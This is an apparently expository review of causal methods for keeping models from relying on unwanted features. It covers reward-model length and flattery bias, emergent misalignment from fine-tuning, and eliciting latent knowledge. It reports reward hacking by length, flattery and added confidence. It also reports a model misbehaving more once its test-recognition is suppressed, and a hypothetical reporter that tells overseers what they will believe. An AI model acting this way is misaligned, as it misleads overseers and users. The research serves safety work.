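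If the bank also counted a certificate that has no effect on repayment in an applicant's favor, applicants could buy the certificate and then default. Góis and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, some classifier based only on causes makes no errors after any sufficiently large adaptation. In the bank example, enough extra income must make anyone repay, whatever their hidden circumstances, and applicants must be able to earn that income. Their experiments used synthetic data. Still, Nastl and Hardt's tasks could not test a shift caused by such adaptation, because nobody in those records was responding to the models.

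### Benchmarks without reversals

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that ordinary training kept up with specialised methods across seven datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such results come from the choice of data. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on an unwanted feature, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they audited still had the pattern, so a model could exploit unwanted features on them without being penalized.

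The audit covered images and text, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), so it doesn't directly show that Nastl and Hardt's tables have the same defect. Their results are consistent with it, though, because the groups of features that gave better accuracy in familiar environments also gave better accuracy in new ones.

Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They found coherent subsets of this kind, some containing more than half of the test examples. Because they searched for failures, we can't use their results to estimate how often a hospital or a bank would encounter one. Similarly, a benchmark chosen because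 ordinary training fails on it can show whether a method removes an unwanted feature, but not how often removing it is worthwhile.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that specialised methods gain most when the unwanted signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does in the digits, and less when the changes are subtle and spread over many dimensions. The gain can also shrink with more training data. In one of their experiments with coloured digits, invariant risk minimization was 72% accurate with 500 training examples, compared with 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91% and 90%.

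A benchmark built from existing records can't show some important reversals. Nastl and Hardt describe a 1990s model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care. They would not receive that care at home, so the model could have recommended home treatment for people at high risk. Finding the mistake required knowing why the asthma patients survived, because no set of hospital patients, however varied, would have revealed it.

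### The smallest sufficient set of features

The Markov boundary is a natural compromise if the causes alone are too few features and the full set may be too many. It is the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. In a causal graph, under standard assumptions, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For lung cancer in the aspirin example, these are smoking, chest pain and aspirin.

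Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested this on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 features. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true Markov boundary. Restricting models to the features in it reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every feature, but by only 2% for LASSO, which drops many features by itself. The reduction was 12% for TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on synthetic tables.

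For ordinary linear regression with p features, n training examples and noise variance σ², fitting the coefficients adds an expected error of

σ² × p / (n − p − 1),

provided that the features include the whole boundary. With 1,000 examples, 200 features add 0.25σ² and 20 features add 0.02σ². More data reduces this cost. Leaving out a member of the boundary causes an error that more data does not remove, unless the remaining features can make up for it.

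Algorithms that estimate the boundary tend to make this more damaging mistake. Wan and colleagues tried three of them. With 200 features, the features selected by the best one gave better predictions than the full table in 99% of tasks for ridge regression but only 37% for TabPFN. None of the three could handle more than 200 features within the computing limit, although the true boundary helps most in larger tables.

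These experiments support selecting features, but they don't replicate Nastl and Hardt's, because the training and test data came from the same distribution. A Markov boundary can also be unstable. If the hospitals don't record smoking, the boundary among the recorded features is aspirin and pain, and an ordinary model that uses those two depends on prescribing habits.

### Accuracy elsewhere and permission to use a feature

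A builder may restrict features to keep a model accurate in new environments, or because some features should not be used even if they improve accuracy everywhere. Nastl and Hardt's evidence concerns the first reason. It is strong evidence against the general advice to use only known causes, but weaker evidence against restricting features because of a specific expected change, such as new prescribing habits.

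The income task shows that the two reasons can favor very different features. Nastl and Hardt count race and gender as causes of income because discrimination affects what people earn. A rule that allowed only causal features would therefore keep race and gender and discard occupation, while a lender concerned about fairness would probably want almost the opposite.

A model with all features is more accurate, and the difference is how much accuracy that lender would lose by restricting the features. The lender may decide to accept that loss, but without evidence from its own data, it could not also promise that the restricted model will be more accurate in the next town.

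## Reward models that must not pay for length or flattery

In the income task, race and gender were causes of the target, but a lender might still want to forbid the model from using them. The same conflict arises when developers train a language model on human preferences. People comparing two answers often choose the longer or more flattering one, so length and flattery are causes of their choices. But developers don't want a chatbot that rambles and flatters.

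The training has two stages. In the first, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

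where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. In the second stage, developers adjust the language model itself to

maximize average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The number β determines how far the model may move from its original behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

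This step amplifies small preferences. Suppose two answers are equally good, the original model produces each half the time, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained model produces the longer answer 98% of the time.

### A cause of the label that nobody wants to reward

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the problem with a graph of four variables:

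- Z, the unwanted factor, such as length
- T, the prompt and the response
- R, the true reward, meaning how good the response really is
- L, the preference label that the rater gives

The arrows are Z → T → R → L, plus a direct arrow Z → L for the raters' bias. Length is a property of the response, not a cause of it, so Z is easier to understand as the writer's tendency to write long responses.

A rule that let the reward model use every cause of the label would let it use length. Comparing groups of raters wouldn't help if all the groups like long answers equally. The model should estimate R, which nobody observes.

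The raters' choices alone can't show how much of length's effect on those choices comes from longer answers being better. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the longer answers may contain more useful information, or the raters may be impressed by length itself. Either explanation can produce the same records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.

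An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing raters the same answer with and without padding, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as padding.

### When a complete answer has to be longer

Suppose people ask a chatbot how to reset a router. An incomplete answer gives only the reset steps and takes 100 words. A complete one also explains how to save the settings first, which takes another 100. Either answer can be padded with 100 words of pleasantries. The developers want a reward of 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one. Raters also prefer longer answers, so a reward model fitted to their choices adds 0.5 for every 100 words.

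| Invented figures | Words | Intended reward | Learned reward | Learned reward after removing its correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, plain | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incomplete, padded | 200 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Complete, plain | 200 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Complete, padded | 300 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If the four answers are equally common, the learned reward rises by 1 for every 100 words on average. Half of that increase comes from the raters' bias and half from complete answers being longer. A developer who removes the whole correlation subtracts 1 per 100 words, twice the actual bias. Explaining how to save the settings then adds 0.5 to the reward instead of 1, and an incomplete plain answer scores the same as a complete padded one. If the explanation took 200 words, it would add nothing.

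Requiring the reward to be statistically independent of length would be worse, because the reward model would have to give every answer the same score. All the 100-word answers are the same, so they all get one reward. The 200-word and 300-word answers would then have to get that reward too, even though only half of the 200-word answers are complete.

A developer who had recorded which answers were complete could estimate the two effects together and subtract the correct 0.5. This is the same remedy as recording whether patients smoke.

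For this reason, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a narrower requirement, that rewards not change with length when the answer's correctness stays the same. Reward and length may still be related overall. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem they had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477), and checked how often each model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

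All five models were biased, but in different directions. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that bias, gave them lower scores, and so sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

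### Penalizing dependence on a named feature

Wang and colleagues adapt the penalty from the review experiments to reward models. They measure Z, for example length, in every response, sort the responses into bins by Z, and penalize differences in reward distribution between each pair of bins. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

The method controls only Z, which the engineer has to name in advance. This limitation is common among correction methods. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes one applied after training that also needs a measure for each bias, such as the number of characters, paragraphs or exclamation marks.

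Wang and colleagues' method also requires the wanted part of the response to be independent of Z. In the router example it isn't, because completeness makes answers longer. They acknowledge that independence doesn't guarantee invariance, which was also true for the review classifier.

To test for flattery, they used questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. They attached "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, trained reward models on this data, and used those models to train a language model with eight billion parameters. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

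| Reward model | Prompts where every response contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty probably did better because the researchers knew which response was preferred before they attached the phrase, as with the suffixes on the Amazon reviews.

In ordinary preference data, raters read the response before they choose, so the response influences the label. Wang and colleagues' graph therefore supports the unconditional penalty, which was much weaker than the other one in this test.

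The experiment is also a limited test of flattery, because the answer the user suggests in these prompts is correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. It shows that the penalty can weaken a model's reliance on a phrase, but not that the model will contradict a user who is wrong.

To test for length bias, Wang and colleagues trained many models with different settings and compared their answers with those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Both penalties gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. Reward models trained with a stronger penalty also ranked shorter responses higher. They interpret this as less bias towards long answers, but a bias towards short answers would have the same effect.

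Neither version of the penalty was best on every dataset. In one set of experiments, the researchers edited review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a concept such as food, then trained models to classify sentiment. On Yelp reviews that mentioned the concept, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy from 70% to 99%. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. The conditional penalty left less bias on the film reviews, so a developer choosing by bias score alone would have picked the less accurate classifier.

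Other teams have had trouble checking these results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left this method out of its flattery test because the code was not public.

### Separating wanted from unwanted information

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the unwanted features. Their reward model sorts its internal information into two parts, one for predicting the reward and one for everything else:

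1. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder compresses this list into a wanted part with 128 numbers and an unwanted part with 512. A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
3. The reward head predicts the raters' choices from the wanted part alone.
4. A second head, the adversary, tries to predict the same choices from the unwanted part. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail.
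5. A decoder reconstructs the original list from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

The difficulty with the label returns in step 4, because the procedure doesn't distinguish features that raters should value from features that merely sway them. The encoder learns to remove from the unwanted part anything that predicts the raters' choices. If raters like long answers, length predicts their choices, so training pushes the encoder to move length into the wanted part.

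The theorem that supports the method has the same gap. It states that the wanted factors can be recovered, up to a reversible relabelling, under these conditions:

- The wanted and unwanted factors together determine the representation, and both can be worked out from it.
- Once the wanted factors are known, the unwanted ones carry no further information about the reward.
- The data come from several environments that differ only in the unwanted factors, and differ enough to expose every one of them.
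- The learned wanted part has the same distribution in every environment.
- The learned part contains all the information needed to predict the reward, and the true wanted factors contain no more than that.

Yang and colleagues define the reward in their derivation as the preference signal from human rankings. If raters favour length for its own sake, the second condition holds only when length counts as a wanted factor, and the theorem then guarantees that the model will recover length. The published algorithm trains on a single dataset and doesn't compare environments, so it doesn't enforce the fourth condition.

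The reward model still did better than an ordinary one in experiments. On mathematics problems, it picked the better of two solutions in 70.1% of familiar cases and 85.6% of cases from new datasets, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for the ordinary model. Language models trained with it solved 74.0% of the familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary reward model.

To measure sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped correct solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the average reward across groups. It was 0.03 for their model, 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method with separate outputs for quality and length. However, each preference pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, so the labels reflected correctness and the test did not include the problem of raters who favor longer answers.

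They also edited only the final answer in a solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, their model lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, and an ordinary reward model did so in 65.0%. This check is useful because a reward model that is insensitive to everything is also insensitive to length.

The flattery experiment used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which is more polite than flattering. The phrase was added to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in training, but appeared equally often on both in the test.

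| Accuracy with the phrase present | Familiar data | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The theory doesn't explain this success, since the phrase did predict the label in training. The limits on information may matter more than the causal split. Removing both limits reduced accuracy on familiar data from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the adversary reduced it only to 67.3%. It may also be easier to discard a fixed phrase than a habit of agreeing with people. Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so the comparison is not independent.

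### Training on answers that differ in one attribute

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask for the opposite of what Wang and colleagues need. Their method, Crome, requires a list of wanted attributes, such as accuracy and completeness, and no list of unwanted ones. A language model supplies the list and writes the training examples:

1. For each question, the language model names five attributes that a good answer should have.
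2. It rewrites the preferred answer to make one attribute worse, and the rejected answer to make one attribute better, while trying to leave everything else alone. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair.
3. The researchers also take pairs of answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model learns to score them equally.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
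5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones together.

In the router example, step 2 would remove the instructions for saving the settings and teach the reward model to prefer the complete answer. Because this also shortens the answer, the model would learn to prefer longer answers too. Step 3 is meant to correct this by putting both answers under a question about cats, where the model should no longer prefer the longer one.

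But a reward model could satisfy both kinds of pair by rewarding length only in relevant answers, so a padded answer about routers would still get extra reward. Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect this way. In their example, the model learns to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant to the question.

Another variant addresses this directly. The language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the reward model learns to score the rewritten and preferred answers equally. This variant performed best on test answers whose wording had been altered. However, the rewriting was imperfect, and the variant with unrelated questions scored higher on a standard benchmark.

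Their proof assumes that no unwanted attribute is an effect of a wanted one, which excludes the router example. It also assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends on only a few wanted attributes and pairs of them, and that each rewrite changes exactly one wanted attribute. The error in the learned weights then grows only with the logarithm of the number of unwanted attributes. This would be a strong guarantee against features nobody thought of, but the researchers concede that unwanted attributes can change along with wanted ones, as when length changes with clarity.

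Naming the wanted attributes can be as hard as naming the unwanted ones. Given a request for a table of two causes of global warming, the language model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as wanted attributes, although elsewhere the paper uses formatting as a standard example of an unwanted one. The model also wrote that omitting essential details increases conciseness, so improving one wanted attribute could damage another.

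The researchers compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table gives accuracy for models based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. RewardBench is a general test of reward models, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better.

| | Familiar data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
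|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly less accurate on familiar data and much more accurate on unfamiliar data, as one would hope from a model that no longer relies on a shortcut. The gains were uneven. When the models scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers directly, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). The team had to reconstruct reWordBench from its description because its makers had not released it.

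A more capable language model wrote the new training pairs, so some of the improvement could come from that model's knowledge instead of the causal design. When the weaker Gemma 3 wrote them, Crome's scores fell to 85.2% and 67.9%, but they were still higher than the scores of both alternatives.

### What the language model does with a corrected reward

All of these accuracy figures come from fixed sets of answers. A language model trained against the reward model may produce high-scoring answers unlike any in those sets.

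Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple length penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model against one of the best available reward models and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text). They used three values of λ, including zero, with four random seeds for each.

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed with λ = 0, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once longer answers no longer increased its reward, the model increased it by expressing more confidence, which the reward model also scored higher.

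They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. In a simple case, the set contains long confident answers, long modest ones and short modest ones, but no short confident ones. Two corrected reward models can give identical scores to every answer in the set but different scores to short confident answers, and training with one of them will teach the language model to write short confident answers. The problem is a lack of overlap, as in the kidney records.

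In Yang and colleagues' experiments, InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, picked the better mathematics solution 66.1% of the time, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the language model trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the familiar problems, while the one trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%. The InfoRM-trained model had stopped giving its final answer in the required format.

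Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded. They recommend starting from at least two different language models, optimizing each against the corrected reward, and examining the resulting answers. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. The researchers prove that such evidence can distinguish the possible outcomes, as long as the tracked features include the one the bias has moved to.

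Their experiment used a crude penalty, not one of the three causal methods, so it doesn't show that those methods fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues' penalty seems the most likely to fail that way, because it also removes one named feature and leaves the others alone. Crome tests its reward model by having a language model write up to 32 answers and letting the reward model pick one. This selects for high reward, but less strongly than training the language model to maximize that reward would.

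Correctness is easy to measure for mathematics and trivia. For open conversation, Yang and colleagues asked another language model which answers people would prefer, and repeated the comparison with two more judges. All three favoured their method. But if the judges prefer long or flattering answers, as the raters do, their agreement is weak evidence about the true reward.

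## Restricting features inside a language model

A developer can penalize long answers or a stock phrase such as "Yes, you are right" by counting words or searching the text. These methods don't work for every feature. A chatbot might behave better when a prompt looks like a safety test, or answer like someone who wishes the user harm, and the training data labels neither. If the model relies on such a feature, its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, must contain a trace of it.

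A researcher can easily intervene on an activation by rerunning the network on the same prompt with that one value changed, but it is hard to find which combination of activations corresponds to the feature.

Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. Let h be the list of activations at one layer and v a list of the same size, scaled to length 1. The amount of the feature present is then z = v·h. There are two common interventions:

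- Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which sets z to zero.
- Steering replaces h with h + cv, which changes z by a chosen amount c.

Under a causal requirement on the feature, the output must stay the same when z changes, over a stated range of values and prompts. Ablation can test this, but it also affects any feature whose direction overlaps with v. If a wanted feature has a direction w with v·w = 0.5, ablating v removes a quarter of it, so a change in the output might come from that loss.

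Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of this kind in *Circuits Updates*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering against a single internal feature connected with refusal raised it to 93%, so the wrong answers on these questions depended largely on that feature. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

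As a second example, many developers would want to require that a model behave the same whether or not it recognizes that someone is testing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but that the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests. This is evidence that the model violated the requirement. However, subtracting any large vector can disturb a model, so the result is more convincing if subtracting other vectors of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

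### A broad tendency learned from narrow data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Another team produced the same effect by fine-tuning a model on 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone.

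Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this with a causal graph. The curator's instructions for creating the data influence both the task (giving medical advice of a certain kind) and a persona (someone who gives harmful advice), and both of these influence the fine-tuned model. Every conversation contains both the task and the persona, so the data lack overlap, meaning examples of one without the other that would separate them.

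The model's answers can be written as a mixture over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Fine-tuning on the flawed medical advice makes the harmful persona more probable, even on non-medical prompts. The model can then give a hostile answer to a question about history, although the training data contained no history.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They kept the insecure code but framed it as serving an educational purpose. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone can't account for it.

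### Finding the persona in the weights

The proposed method, GRASP, doesn't require anyone to label the persona in advance. It looks for it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. The researchers use LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights alone.
2. Split each correction into simple patterns, ordered by strength, with a singular value decomposition. Each pattern reads one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u in its output. Keep the strongest pattern and discard the fine-tuned model.
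3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, replace the gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ, which removes the part that matches the pattern.

If the pattern reads the first input number and writes to the first output number, step 3 blocks changes to the one weight that connects them. That weight keeps its original value, and the layer can still learn to use the first input number for other outputs.

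The strongest pattern should be the persona because the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, whereas a varied task pushes them in many ways. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how closely the pattern found matches the persona's. With unlimited data, the match, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r),

where a is the average strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of roughly equal patterns over which the task is spread. If the persona is ten times as strong as the task and the task has 25 patterns, the match is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and the task has four patterns, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

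The proof treats the total change in the weights as a sum of gradient updates in which the persona's direction stays fixed. Real gradients change as the model learns, so the proof is only a rough guide to what happens over a full training run. In the medical model, the strongest pattern did stand out. It accounted for 60% of the variance in the weight changes on average and was 2.3 times as strong as the next one.

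The persona has to be strong because the method targets associations that are improbable under the original model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method leaves natural associations alone. But builders may want to forbid an association the model already has, such as one between gender and profession. GRASP would not remove it, because it only stops fine-tuning from adding to the model's reliance on a feature. The researchers also advise inspecting the pattern and judging whether it is worth removing, so someone still has to decide what the model may use.

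### Removing a direction or preventing new reliance on it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a stronger restriction. It removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In both versions, a person must label the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

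If the original model used one of those directions for legitimate purposes, CAFT removes those uses too. GRASP is meant to avoid this. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They asked it eight general questions 100 times each, and measured how often it wrote insecure code, as the data had taught it to do, on 1,000 held-out tasks.

| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | Insecure code, the trained task |
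|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After two epochs, GRASP did about as well as CAFT on the task, with less misalignment. GRASP clearly outperformed CAFT on both measures only after a third epoch, and CAFT might also have improved with more training.

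The rows for the labelled direction show a weakness of any method that blocks a single route. Misalignment almost disappeared after one epoch but returned after two. The researchers attribute its return to the model encoding the persona in other directions. With GRASP, misalignment didn't return in up to three epochs. The comparison doesn't include blocking a random pattern or the second-strongest one, which would show how much of the benefit depends on having found the right pattern.

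For the medical data, they used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the original CAFT with their own variant, which ablates a direction taken from the weights, as in GRASP, and uses a few labelled examples to choose the layers. They also tried ablating the direction only after training, when the model answers questions.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Adherence on medical questions (0 to 5) |
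|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| CAFT variant | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Ablation only when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Adherence measures how closely the model's answers to medical questions follow the instructions that produced the flawed data, so a high score means the model gives subtly bad advice. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can separate a narrow task from its broad side effect, but it doesn't help a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on bad advice by mistake and wants correct medical answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that the task and the misalignment can't be cleanly separated here.

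The percentages also represent few misaligned answers. Out of 800 answers per method, 2.7% is about 21, 1.3% is about 10 and 0.5% is about 4. GRASP's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is probably real, but its advantage over the CAFT variant could be due to chance, and the CAFT variant had the better adherence score. Ablation after training had a more obvious drawback, since the model engaged with only a third of the medical questions.

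In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on 3,407 human-written Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. On political topics unrelated to finance, the estimated probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. GRASP also gave more substantial financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so in this case it did better on both measures without fine-tuning.

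### Why activations don't identify a hidden variable

If a persona takes up several directions, GRASP's theory identifies the space they span but not the individual directions within it. This is an instance of a general problem with latent variables, which influence the data but are not recorded.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two activations depend on two latent variables, malice M and confidence C:

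- x₁ = M + C
- x₂ = M − C

M and C are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The activations x₁ and x₂ are then also independent and normal, with variance 2. But the activations could also come from two other independent variables, P and Q, with the same distribution as M and C, such that x₁ = √2 × P and x₂ = √2 × Q. Both explanations produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so running more prompts can't distinguish them. Yet setting M to zero changes both activations, while setting P to zero changes only x₁. A developer who wants to forbid malice therefore can't tell from the activations which intervention to use.

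Further information can settle the question:

- Interventions. The researchers change the model's instructions in a way that raises malice by 1 and leaves confidence alone. Both activations rise by 1 on average, which neither P nor Q could cause by itself. Given that M and C are independent, malice must be (x₁ + x₂) / 2.
- Paired data. They compare two runs on the same prompt that differ only in malice. The activations differ by equal amounts, which reveals the same direction.
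- Labels. They know the amount of malice in some of the answers and fit it to the activations. The fit gives each activation a weight of ½.

All of these depend on knowledge about malice that the activations don't contain. If the new instructions also made the model more confident, the intervention would identify the wrong direction. The educational version of the insecure-code data comes close to paired data, because the code stayed the same while the persona changed.

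The example uses normal distributions because they make the ambiguity easy to see. If the activations are a linear mixture of independent, non-normal latent variables, independence is enough to recover those variables up to order and scale. It is not enough when the mixture is nonlinear, which is more realistic for a network with many layers.

The fact that a direction looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that it is the right variable. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

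### Reading facts before the model predicts what people will see

Labels identify a latent variable only if they match it in cases where it differs from other variables that could explain them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, centers on this difficulty. Its main example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Another, the reporter, takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

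People can train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would give the right answer in every one of these scenes:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

They disagree only when something fools the people watching, for example when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The training data can't include labelled scenes of this kind, because the labellers would be fooled too. If mistaken labels do get in, they favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

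The causal order of events suggests a way to tell the reporters apart. The location of the diamond influences the video, and the video influences what people believe. The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so it is downstream of everything else. Christiano and colleagues consider letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalizing it for the computation needed to produce them:

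total loss = error in the answers + α × computation needed for the activations it reads + β × its own computation

The last term is there because the reporter could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.

Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to simulate a robbery. The thief takes the diamond at step 40, and the video is complete at step 100. The direct translator can answer after step 40. The human simulator has to wait until step 100, because a clue such as a rip in the thief's fake screen might appear late in the video. Its penalty for reading activations is therefore more than twice as large, and training should favour the direct translator.

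Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample to their own proposal. A skilled thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. If the tampering happens at step 20, the theft is not yet determined at that point, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe.

A third kind of reporter can take advantage of this by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is safe. In this robbery it stops at step 20 and answers that the diamond is safe. In the training scenes, where people's beliefs are correct, the same shortcut gives the right answers and sometimes lets the reporter stop earlier than the direct translator could, so the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

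The penalty fails because it limits how far into the computation a reporter may read, while the requirement is about what the reporter uses the information for. People's future beliefs are downstream of the diamond in the honest case, but the predictor can sometimes infer those beliefs from earlier events. Deleting the ink column had the same problem, because the ruler column still carried the information.

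The counterexample is a thought experiment and doesn't show that the penalty would fail in an actual network. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough for them to reject the penalty as a complete solution. They later ran a prize competition for better ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, most entries explored approaches the group had already considered.

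### What current tools can supply

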